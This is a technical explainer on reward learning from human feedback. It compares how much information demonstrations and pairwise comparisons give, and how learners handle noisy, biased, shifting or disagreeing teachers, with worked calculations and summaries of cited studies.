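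A ranking of ten attempts provides at most 21.8 bits, because ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 21.8. The ranking implies 45 pairwise comparisons, but most of them follow from the others. T-REX's 6,000 pairs of clips came from a ranking of 12 games, which by the same calculation provides at most 29 bits.

A demonstration that picks one path out of $M$ possible ones provides up to $\log_2 M$ bits. If a path has 20 steps and each step can go in four directions, there are about a trillion paths, so one demonstration provides at most 40 bits. By this measure, it can provide as much information as 40 comparisons.

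### Bits about the path and bits about the reward

Most of those 40 bits describe the path, not the reward that the learner has to infer. In the mug-carrying task of Hwang and colleagues, there were 242 possible combinations of wishes, so a demonstration could provide no more than 7.9 bits about them. The real figure is lower, because different combinations often lead to the same best path. If the 242 combinations were split about equally among eight best paths, a perfect demonstration would provide about three bits.

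A demonstration provides those three bits only if the teacher always takes the best path. If the teacher takes the best of the eight paths 65 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, the demonstration provides 1.1 bits, about as much as one perfect comparison. Mistakes also make comparisons less informative. A teacher who picks the better option 95 per cent of the time provides 0.71 bits per answer, and one who does so 73 per cent of the time provides 0.16.

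These figures assume that the learner knows how often the teacher errs and that the errors are random. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier work in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. A robot that took their driving as evidence of their wishes would therefore learn the wrong reward.

### Every signal as a choice

To compare kinds of feedback, or to combine them, a learner needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each one as a choice from a set of options $C$, made by someone who tends to choose what the reward function $R$ scores highly:

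$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks high-reward options. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random. When the options are two paths, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Other kinds of feedback need more interpretation.

| Feedback | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
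|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two paths | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path they could have performed | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Off switch | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Standing still from that moment, or finishing the plan |
| "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction they could have given | Any path that fits the instruction |
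| An untrodden carpet | Every state in which people could have left the room | Past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

A demonstration gives more information than a comparison because the teacher chose it over many alternatives at once. But the learner has to guess what those alternatives were, whereas in a comparison the teacher and the learner both know the options. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the learner guesses wrong, it can infer a worse reward. If a cable stops the teacher from moving the arm to the right, a learner that doesn't know about the cable will conclude that the teacher dislikes paths on the right.

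If the person's choices are independent once the reward is fixed, the learner can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. It can also select whichever kind should most reduce uncertainty about the reward, after subtracting a penalty for the person's time.

### Careless teachers

The formula also shows that which kind of feedback is better depends on $\beta$. Suppose a path can pass a laptop at any of three distances and three heights, making nine possible paths, and the robot scores the distances and the heights as −1, 0 and 1. The robot knows that the person cares equally about distance and height, but not whether they want more or less of each, so four rewards are possible. The table gives the average information about the reward from one demonstration and from the most informative comparison.

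| Teacher | Demonstrates the best path | Bits per demonstration | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful ($\beta = 2$) | 75% of the time | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| Careless ($\beta = 0.25$) | 18% of the time | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The careful teacher's demonstration shows both of the teacher's wishes at once, which no single comparison can do. The careless teacher often takes a middling path, which reveals little about either wish. A comparison helps this teacher because the robot can limit the choice to two extreme paths.

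A wrong assumption about $\beta$ can do more damage than the teacher's carelessness. If the careless teacher demonstrates the widest path, the robot should be 62 per cent sure that they want more distance, but it will be 98 per cent sure if it mistakes them for the careful teacher.

### Contests between simulated teachers

Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons on eight grids of 25 by 25 cells, where the reward depended on each cell's colour. For each of 50 different rewards, a simulated teacher who made no mistakes gave ten pieces of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed them further. A learner that could request either kind ended with better rewards than one using only demonstrations, and needed fewer requests than one using only comparisons. The rule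 for choosing between them slightly favoured demonstrations, because it used the expected result for demonstrations but the worst case for comparisons.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern with four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. On a small grid with two features, they measured what share of possible weights was still consistent with the feedback after 1 to 20 pieces. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every number of pieces. Comparisons came close from about 15 pieces onwards, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off at much larger shares.

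With unlimited feedback, the order of demonstrations and comparisons reverses. Larian and colleagues prove that, outside some degenerate cases, a full set of comparisons rules out more reward functions than a full set of demonstrations. Demonstrations show only that the best path is better than others from the same starting point, while comparisons can also rank two poor paths.

The budget test used random comparisons, so it probably understates the value of comparisons, since a robot can choose more informative pairs. In a set of grids with lava, random comparisons did worse than emergency stops because two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered it.

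Larian and colleagues also prove that no amount of feedback in one environment can determine the reward if other environments contain contrasts that the first one lacks. Their method therefore first picks informative layouts, then informative feedback within them. They generated 50 layouts of each of two kinds and held back ten for testing. With this method, demonstrations, comparisons and corrections all led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour in the unseen layouts. Demonstrations needed an average of 4.9 layouts, comparisons and corrections 6.9, and emergency stops 8.9. The teacher again made no errors and knew the true weights when choosing what to show.

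The broadest test is the least favourable to demonstrations. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, most of them involving walking robots or driving. The six kinds were demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, descriptions that give a value to a group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. Each kind had 10,000 items.

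The two kinds of feedback based on groups of situations generally produced the best behaviour, although demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Other kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of feedback items, comparisons lost relatively little performance, while ratings and descriptions lost more. They caution that how they drew the smaller samples may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage.

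Several details of the design affect this ranking. The researchers turned each demonstration into a single comparison with a stretch of random behaviour, so the learner made little use of the other paths the expert had not chosen. They also left out comparisons between paths of nearly equal reward, which people find hardest. Each description was the average true reward of a group of situations, a number few people could supply. The results compare ways of using a known reward to train a robot, so they provide little evidence about which kind of feedback people would find easiest to give.

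### Demonstrations first, then questions

Bıyık and colleagues combine the two signals in a fixed order. Demonstrations give the robot a rough estimate of the reward, and the robot then chooses questions to refine it. To value a question, it subtracts the person's expected uncertainty about the answer from its own:

$$\text{information} = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{robot's belief}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{true reward})\big]$$

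$H$ is uncertainty in bits. A robot learning how fast to merge into traffic might ask whether 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is better. The robot can't predict the answer, so the first term is close to 1. But the person can't tell the options apart, so the second term is also close to 1 and the question provides almost no information. An older method scored questions only by how evenly the answers would split, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that it rates a question with two identical options as ideal. With their formula, questions that are easy to answer are also more informative, so saving the person effort doesn't have to slow the robot's learning.

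They also argue that demonstrations should come first, because a demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. This is clearly right for a single question but less certain for a series, since the robot picks each question without planning ahead, and individually good questions don't always make the best series. The argument also depends on people demonstrating equally well before and after the questions, although a question may remind them of something they had neglected.

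In simulations and two user studies with a robot arm, the combined method learned rewards more efficiently than methods that used only one source or both in a different order, and users preferred it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) had already found that an earlier version was significantly more efficient in simulation than asking questions alone.

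Combining different kinds of feedback does not always help. When Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards learned from all six kinds, the result matched the best single kind for one running robot, but for a two-legged walker it was no better than the single kinds did on average. In preliminary tests, leaving out corrections, the weakest kind, worked better than including all six. *MAVRL* (2026) instead trains one reward on all the feedback together, with a separate probability model for each kind, and reports better rewards and more robust behaviour.

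### What to count as effort

A fair comparison has to count several costs, and most studies count only the first one or two.

| Cost | Why it matters | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | One demonstration can replace several comparisons | Jeon and colleagues, Larian and colleagues and Metz and colleagues |
| States | A long path contains more data than a short one | Metz and colleagues, who cut paths to at most 50 steps, and the feature-trace experiments |
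| Minutes | Watching two 15-second paths takes 30 seconds | None of the three simulated contests |
| Mental and physical effort | A quick task can still be tiring | Merker and colleagues |
| Preparation | Someone has to build the simulator, the features and the scenes | Larian and colleagues, in part, by counting layouts |
| Knowing which feature is missing | A teacher who knows this can teach it directly | No one, since researchers usually supply it |

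Merker and colleagues compared scores on a standard workload questionnaire from their two studies, one with questions about pairs of paths and one with demonstrations on a robot arm. In both, the robot had named the neglected feature. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Without physical demand, the overall scores were 20.1 and 22.7.

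Answering questions therefore took less physical effort, but there is little evidence that it took less mental effort. The comparison also covers only workload, not how much the robot learned per unit of effort. Within the question group, naming the uncertain feature significantly reduced the workload, while a better starting estimate of the reward did not. The wording of a question may matter as much to the person as the choice between questions and demonstrations.

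Comparisons can also need more preparation. Merker and colleagues showed the paths in simulation because a real arm might move dangerously while showing a bad one, and a safety filter would have hidden the bad ones from the person. Demonstrations need an arm that people can guide safely, but they don't need a set of alternatives to compare. Both methods usually start from a list of features that somebody has already written. Bobu and colleagues observe that a better-structured representation always takes more human effort, so a study that starts counting after the features exist leaves out some of that effort. For example, the tenfold saving with calibrated features came after 100 questions about each feature.

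### Spending a person's time

When effort is measured in time, the earlier example gives a rough rule. The careful teacher's demonstration provides 1.8 times as much information as the best comparison, so if a comparison takes ten seconds, the demonstration is the better use of time only if it takes less than about 18 seconds. With ten such features instead of two, the demonstration would provide about eight times as much information and could take up to about 80 seconds. This assumes that the teacher takes equal care over all ten features, which is unlikely given the lapses of attention in Merker and colleagues' studies. For the careless teacher, the comparison is the better use of time unless it takes longer than the demonstration.

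A few demonstrations are therefore a sensible start when the person can perform the task reasonably well and the robot has little information. Once new demonstrations resemble earlier ones, they are no longer worth the effort, and the robot should instead ask the person to compare pairs that differ in ways it is still unsure about. Bıyık and colleagues stop asking when even the best remaining question would take more effort than its information justifies, though someone must first decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

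Comparisons are the better choice from the start when people can judge a task but not perform it, or when performing it is tiring or dangerous. Ranking works well when several attempts already exist, because sorting ten of them can provide as much information as 22 perfect comparisons without having to show people 22 separate pairs.

If the robot lacks the feature that matters, neither signal is efficient, because each answer has to help define the feature as well as set its weight. A person who knows what is missing will probably do better to give a few feature traces and then a correction or comparison to set the weight. For a text classifier, the similar choice is between editing an example and writing a new one, and the better option also depended on what each cost.

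## What happens when teachers are inconsistent?

Measuring a teacher's effort in bits assumes that errors are random and that the learner knows how often they occur. Real teachers also misread a question the same way every time, change their minds and disagree with one another. An inconsistent teacher is a person or group whose signals cannot all be true of one fixed concept. The right remedy depends on the cause, which asking the question again can help identify.

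| Cause | Example | Same person, asked again | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Presses the wrong button | Usually gives the right answer | Usually gives the right answer |
| Repeated mistake | Judges straight-line distance when the question is about horizontal distance | Gives the same wrong answer | May expose the mistake, unless they share it |
| Shifting standard | Wants more room for a full mug, but the robot doesn't record how full the mug is | May answer differently when circumstances change | May vary in the same way |
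| Different concepts | Means something unusual by "formal shoe" | Gives the same answer | Gives a different answer |

A teacher who keeps making the same mistake is technically consistent, but with a concept other than the intended one. This section includes such teachers because the learner can't tell them from good ones.

### Random slips

A teacher can see perfectly well which of two arm positions is closer to the laptop and still press the wrong button. If this happens in a fraction $e$ of clear cases, the right answer wins only $1-e$ of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model turns that rate into a gap of at most

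$$\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The largest possible gap is 2.2 if the teacher reverses 10 per cent of answers and 1.1 if the teacher reverses 25 per cent. Smaller gaps shrink too, because reversing a fraction $e$ of answers turns a probability $p$ into $e + (1-2e)p$.

| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% of answers reversed | Fitted gap, 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.09 |

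If a teacher answers wrongly less than half the time, the order of the scores stays correct, but the gaps between them shrink unevenly. When 25 per cent of answers are wrong, a gap that should be six times as wide as another appears only 2.3 times as wide, and rescaling the scores cannot correct this.

The limit applies to two cases that the teacher compares only with each other. If A, B and C are all clearly different and the teacher gets 10 per cent of the answers about each pair wrong, the best single set of scores puts neighbours 1.6 apart and the outer pair 3.3 apart.

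These calculations assume unlimited answers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens with a limited number, using simulated teachers with different faults to train two walking robots and two robot arms. One teacher reversed 10 per cent of its answers at random, and another made more errors the closer two clips were in quality. Both learning methods in the study often performed poorly with these teachers, although they did fairly well with teachers that made no errors. With few answers, the errors don't cancel out, and a robot searching for high reward may find behaviour that the errors caused to be overrated. Wrong rankings had affected T-REX's hopping robot less.

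Human answers can be much worse than this. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that in two collections of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand, 60 and 55 per cent of the answers contradicted the task's own reward. The paper treats these answers as noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time. Unless the samples were small, people were probably judging by something else, either because they had a different concept in mind or because they kept making the same mistake.

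### Repeated mistakes

A person must choose which of two arm positions is horizontally closer to a laptop. Position A is 20 centimetres to the side of the laptop and 10 above it, and position B is 10 to the side and 30 above, so the right answer is B. Someone judging by eye may use straight-line distance instead, which is 22 centimetres for A and 32 for B, and choose A every time.

The learner then fits straight-line distance, and its loss can fall as low as it would with a perfect teacher. More answers of this kind only make the learner more confident in that feature. A robot that uses it may carry coffee high above a laptop, where the straight-line distance is large but a spill would still land on the keyboard. People who edit text can cause a similar problem when they make sentences false by inserting "not", because a classifier can learn to use that word as a new shortcut.

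Lee and colleagues also simulated a short-sighted teacher, for whom each step of a clip counts 10 per cent less than the one after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65 per cent of the weight, so a learner that weighs all steps equally will tend to rate the whole clip as good when only the ending was.

Sometimes the learner is wrong about which question the person is answering. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this using a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements). In the game, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50.

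Suppose a driver collects three coins in one three-move clip while moving directly away from the goal, and in another drives three moves towards the goal without collecting any. The first clip earns 0 points and the second −3, so a person who adds up points prefers the first. But the first clip ends six moves further from the goal than the second, which leaves it three points behind overall if there are no more coins. A person who thinks ahead therefore prefers the second. Most learning methods assume that people add up points, so they would treat the answer of someone who thinks ahead as a mistake, or learn the wrong reward from it.

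### Traces that go backwards or start in the wrong place

One slip of the hand in a feature trace can affect many comparisons. A person leads the arm away from the laptop, and the recorded distances are 0, 10, 20, 30, 20, 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres. Only two of the eight steps move back toward the laptop. The program forms 36 pairs from the nine states and marks the earlier state in each pair as closer to the laptop. This label is wrong for five pairs, and another five should be ties because the distances are equal.

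The number of wrong pairs grows roughly with the square of the length of the backward stretch. In a steady trace of 31 states, drifting back for four steps produces 25 wrong pairs out of 465, and drifting back for eight produces 113. Someone answering 465 separate questions would have to make 113 mistakes to match the eight-step drift. Other traces can correct an accidental drift, but not if the arm catches at the same point every time.

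Starting a trace at the wrong level causes a different error. Suppose nine traces start directly above the laptop and end 30 centimetres away, and a tenth starts 15 centimetres to the right. FERL, the method of Bobu and colleagues, treats all ten starting points as equivalent, as if the tenth were also directly above the laptop. But the other nine traces imply that the tenth starting point should be about halfway down the scale. The network can partly fit the conflicting traces by raising the value at 15 centimetres in every direction, or it can fit all ten by learning that the danger zone extends further on the right.

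The wrong start has a lot of influence because, with the settings in the 2022 experiments, each tie counts as much as 50 ordered pairs. The nine false ties therefore count as much as 450 pairs, nearly as many as a whole trace contains. The person can remove the contradiction by stating that the tenth trace starts at 50 per cent, but only if they notice that it starts at a different level. Errors of both kinds may have contributed to the novices' weaker results with FERL, though the study did not separate their effects.

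### Standards that shift

A person wants the robot to take a detour around the laptop when the mug is full and the direct route when it is empty. The mug is full in 70 per cent of the comparisons, but the robot's inputs don't include fullness. The detour therefore wins 70 per cent of the time, and the learner fits a gap of 0.85 between the two routes. It would fit the same gap for someone who always wants the detour but chooses the direct route by mistake 30 per cent of the time. Adding fullness to the inputs removes the contradiction, which more answers alone would not do.

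Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a person's answer but is absent from the learner's inputs, such as the fullness of a mug, the day of the week, the instructions the person received or the person's identity.

Some shifts in a person's ratings have no obvious cause. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in two public datasets for cases where the same person rated nearly the same thing twice on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of such pairs in the first dataset and 36 per cent in the second. One person rated the same exchange of greetings, "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100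 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Inattention does not seem to fully explain the contradictions, since they persisted among people who had passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion and form one when asked. They sorted 44 contradictory ratings of identical exchanges by likely cause and attributed 25 to the person having no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have weighed different considerations each time. These labels depend on the researchers' reading of each case.

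The evidence also covers only numerical ratings, not comparisons. A person whose use of the rating scale drifts from day to day might still choose consistently between two answers shown together, but neither dataset tests this.

### Several people and one score

People can disagree about a concept even when it has a written definition. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had five annotators decide which of 100 messages were questions that needed a long answer. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then refined the definition, and agreement on a new set was 0.55. The new set was harder, so the lower score doesn't show whether the new wording helped.

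Judgements of quality depend more on taste. In two datasets of preference pairs, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people disagreed about how long an answer should be, how to format it, and whether and how a chatbot should refuse a request.

Fitting a single set of scores to the answers of people who disagree can give strange results. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three routes A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Each person's answers are perfectly consistent. The table shows how often each route wins and the scores that best fit the answers if people compare all three pairs equally often.

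| Route | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | **0.31** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to B and A to C, but B gets the highest score. This happens because training stops changing a case's score when its predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the fitted scores rank cases by average win rate.

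Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general for unlimited data and equally frequent pairs. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. Developers who fit one score to many people's pooled answers are therefore using this rule, whether or not they intend to.

B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent of people rank A last. But the result depends on choices that look technical. If the researchers leave out route C, A wins. A also wins if they keep all three routes but never ask anyone to compare B with C, because A then scores 0.41 above both. People can also gain by lying, a known weakness of the Borda count. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40 per cent and A comes first.

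Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent of the users are well off and find it a slight nuisance (−1), and 20 per cent need it badly (+10), the average benefit is +1.2. But 80 per cent of the users say no, so the chatbot learns to omit the information.

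Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit. Comparisons do give the right order when the hidden context acts like similar, independent noise on every option. Random errors of judgement can meet that condition, but a minority with a strong need does not. Giving intense preferences more weight is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

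### Cycles

Some sets of answers fit no order. If a third of people rank three films A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the last third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers best by giving all three films the same score, so it predicts 0.5 for every pair. Its average loss stays at 0.69 however much data it receives, the same as if everyone answered at random.

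A single teacher can produce the same pattern by considering plot one day and acting the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that language models' contradictory choices can likewise come from a mixture of several coherent rankings.

Evidence on how often people produce such cycles is harder to find. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Klimenko for the claim that people produce them, but it measures only language models. When the models reasoned before choosing between two texts, they were more accurate but also produced more cycles, so a set of choices without cycles is not necessarily better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses models that can represent cycles by giving each option a list of numbers instead of one score. These models describe the contradiction faithfully,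 but they don't give a single ranking for picking the best option.

### How demonstrations degrade

The same four problems affect demonstrations differently. A random slip in a demonstration can be small, and averaging reduces it further. If a person's hand misses the intended distance by about 5 centimetres each time, the average of ten demonstrations is typically off by 1.6 centimetres. A slip in a comparison reverses the answer, though the Bradley–Terry loss limits how far one answer can move a score.

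Physical limits can make a teacher repeat the same error in every demonstration. For example, someone who can't comfortably reach far enough from a laptop will always demonstrate too small a distance.

Disagreement among teachers can be more dangerous in demonstrations than in comparisons. Suppose half the teachers steer left around the laptop and half steer right. An imitation learner that fits the average path goes straight over it, which no one wanted. Comparisons avoid this problem here because left and right tie, and both always beat the middle. An imitation learner that can represent two separate paths would also avoid the problem.

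### Letting people say "equal" or "can't say"

A teacher forced to choose between two nearly equal cases has to report a difference they don't see. Two of Lee and colleagues' simulated teachers could avoid this. One called two clips equal when their rewards were close, and the other skipped a question when neither clip showed the desired behaviour. On the difficult four-legged walking task, both led to better behaviour than a teacher who always picked the clip with the higher reward. These options are very easy to offer, but a simulated teacher uses them by an exact rule, while a tired person may press "equal" to get through the questions.

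The label "equal" should mean that an individual teacher sees no difference between A and B. If half the teachers strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, recording a tie hides their disagreement.

Teachers can also give finer answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that training on these answers greatly reduced the number of pairs that a reward model got wrong by a large margin. But finer answers allow more kinds of error, since a teacher can pick the better item and still misjudge how much better it is.

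### Asking again

Repeating questions reduces random mistakes but yields much less information from the same number of answers. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. But 300 answers about 300 different pairs provide up to 159 bits of information, while three answers about each of 100 pairs provide about 82 if the learner keeps only the majority. A learner that can tolerate some noise does better with new questions.

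Repeating questions is more valuable for diagnosis. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset, some in different words, to find out where a person's answers are unstable. Most datasets contain no such repeats, so nobody can check them this way afterwards. The test can't detect a mistake that a person makes every time, or a person who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something else.

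How researchers handle unstable or disputed answers matters as much as finding them. In the second dataset, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. But the filter may simply favour people who use the end of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything at 100 can hardly contradict themselves. Greater consistency therefore doesn't show that these annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

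Discarding disputed answers can also erase a minority's concept. In the example with three routes, replacing each set of answers with the majority's verdict leaves the labels A over B, A over C, and B over C. These labels are consistent with each other but don't show that 40 per cent of people rank A last. Keeping only the unanimous pairs leaves B over C and no information about A.

### Correcting the loss

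If the learner knows the rate of random slips, it can correct for them. *Robust DPO*, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, replaces the ordinary loss $L$ with

$$L' = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label}) - e\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2e}$$

With scores of 2 and 1 and $e = 0.1$, the corrected loss is 0.19 for a correct answer and 1.44 for a wrong one. Nine correct answers and one wrong one average 0.31, the ordinary loss for a correct answer, so the slips cancel out on average.

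The correction requires no extra answers, but it does require a value for $e$, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that estimates of such error rates can be brittle. If each pair has only one label, the corrected loss keeps falling without limit as the scores move apart, so training must penalize large scores or stop early. The formula also treats a dissenting opinion as a mistake.

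A simpler measure is label smoothing, which trains towards a target of 0.95 instead of 1 for the chosen clip. It made little difference when Lee and colleagues tested it with the teacher who was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

### Estimating each teacher's reliability

A learner that knows who gave each answer can estimate how far to trust each person. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give teacher $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$:

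$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (s_A - s_B)}}$$

The trust value works like the reliability $\beta$ in Jeon and colleagues' formula, where 0 means random choice, except that the trust value can also be negative. At −1, the model treats the teacher as likely to prefer the worse case and learns from the reverse of each answer. Training adjusts the trust values and the scores together, and the teachers' questions don't have to overlap.

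The formula alone doesn't determine which direction is right, because reversing all the scores and all the trust values leaves every probability unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting all the scores at zero and trusting every teacher equally, so the majority determines the initial direction. With three reliable simulated teachers and one who always preferred the worse option, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs, compared with 36 per cent of runs when it started from large random scores. With one reliable teacher and three who always preferred the worse option, starting from zero failed every time.

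In further tests with simulated teachers on four robot tasks, the method produced better behaviour than trusting every teacher equally. It also partly distinguished teachers who consistently reversed their answers from those who reversed only some. The inconsistent teachers ended up with trust near zero or slightly above, so the learner largely ignored them.

This remedy is risky when teachers have different concepts. If most people like wide detours and a few prefer short routes, the minority's answers look exactly like those of the reversed teachers in these experiments. The learner would count the minority's sincere answers as further evidence for wide detours.

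### Keeping more than one answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the learner predict a range of scores for each case. In one version, each case has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability of a choice is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A wide spread indicates that something outside the inputs affects people's answers. The developer can then avoid disputed cases by comparing the low end of each range instead of the average. An answer with an average of 2 and a spread of 2 has a first percentile of −2.65. One with an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5 has a first percentile of −0.16, so it wins by this cautious measure.

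They tested the idea on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the more harmless one. The learner wasn't told which standard had been used for each choice. The harmful answers in the table came from "jailbreaks", requests worded to get around a chatbot's safety training. The last two rows use a second version of the method, which gives each case a probability for each of several possible scores.

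| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, judged by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the learned range cautiously, as learning a range did not help by itself. This caution lowered agreement about helpfulness by two percentage points. These figures describe how reward models scored existing answers, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores.

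A range shows that people disagree, but not who holds which view. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains several reward models at once to capture different patterns in the answers, and reports better behaviour on simulated robot tasks than methods that fit a single reward. Someone still has to decide what the robot should do when the patterns conflict.

### Practice with feedback

The remaining option is to train the teachers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to add up the points in a clip and another to judge how close the clip came to the best possible play, then let both groups practise with feedback. Each group had ten people, and each person made 50 comparisons. Both trained groups' answers fitted the intended rule significantly better than an untrained group's did.

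Better conformity did not always produce a better reward. Answers from people trained to think about the best possible play led to good behaviour more often than untrained answers did, but answers from those trained to add up points led to comparatively poor behaviour. When people applied their training to a new game, only the simpler rule, adding up points, carried over. The researchers suspect that the other group was tired, and its members reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question is easier than training people, but it had a significant effect only for some rules in some settings.

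Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, trained people to give numerical rewards, which require more precision than comparisons. Twenty novices used a slider to reward eight movements of a small robot arm. Half of them, the guided group, practised with the ideal reward displayed beside their own. On the skill they had practised, the guided group's errors fell by 83 per cent, and the robot's path came 89 per cent closer to the ideal. On a second skill, the group's errors fell by 64 per cent and the robot's path error fell by 70 per cent. The paper presents the 70 per cent fall as a main result, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The unguided group did not improve significantly on either skill.

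Ten more people learned to demonstrate the movements instead of giving rewards. Their robots followed the ideal path more closely for the first 2.8 seconds on the first skill and the first 0.7 seconds on the second. After that, the robots trained with rewards did better. Both groups of teachers were trained and taught only two simple reaching tasks, and the results don't show how well teaching by comparison would have worked.

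This kind of practice needs a known right answer. In one exercise, the researchers' reward penalised large movements, so moving the arm all the way to the target in a single step earned −100, the lowest reward on the scale. A novice might reasonably have thought that movement was the best one. The training made people more consistent partly by replacing their concept with the researchers'. That suits a factory task with a fixed standard, but not a robot that is supposed to learn what its owner wants.
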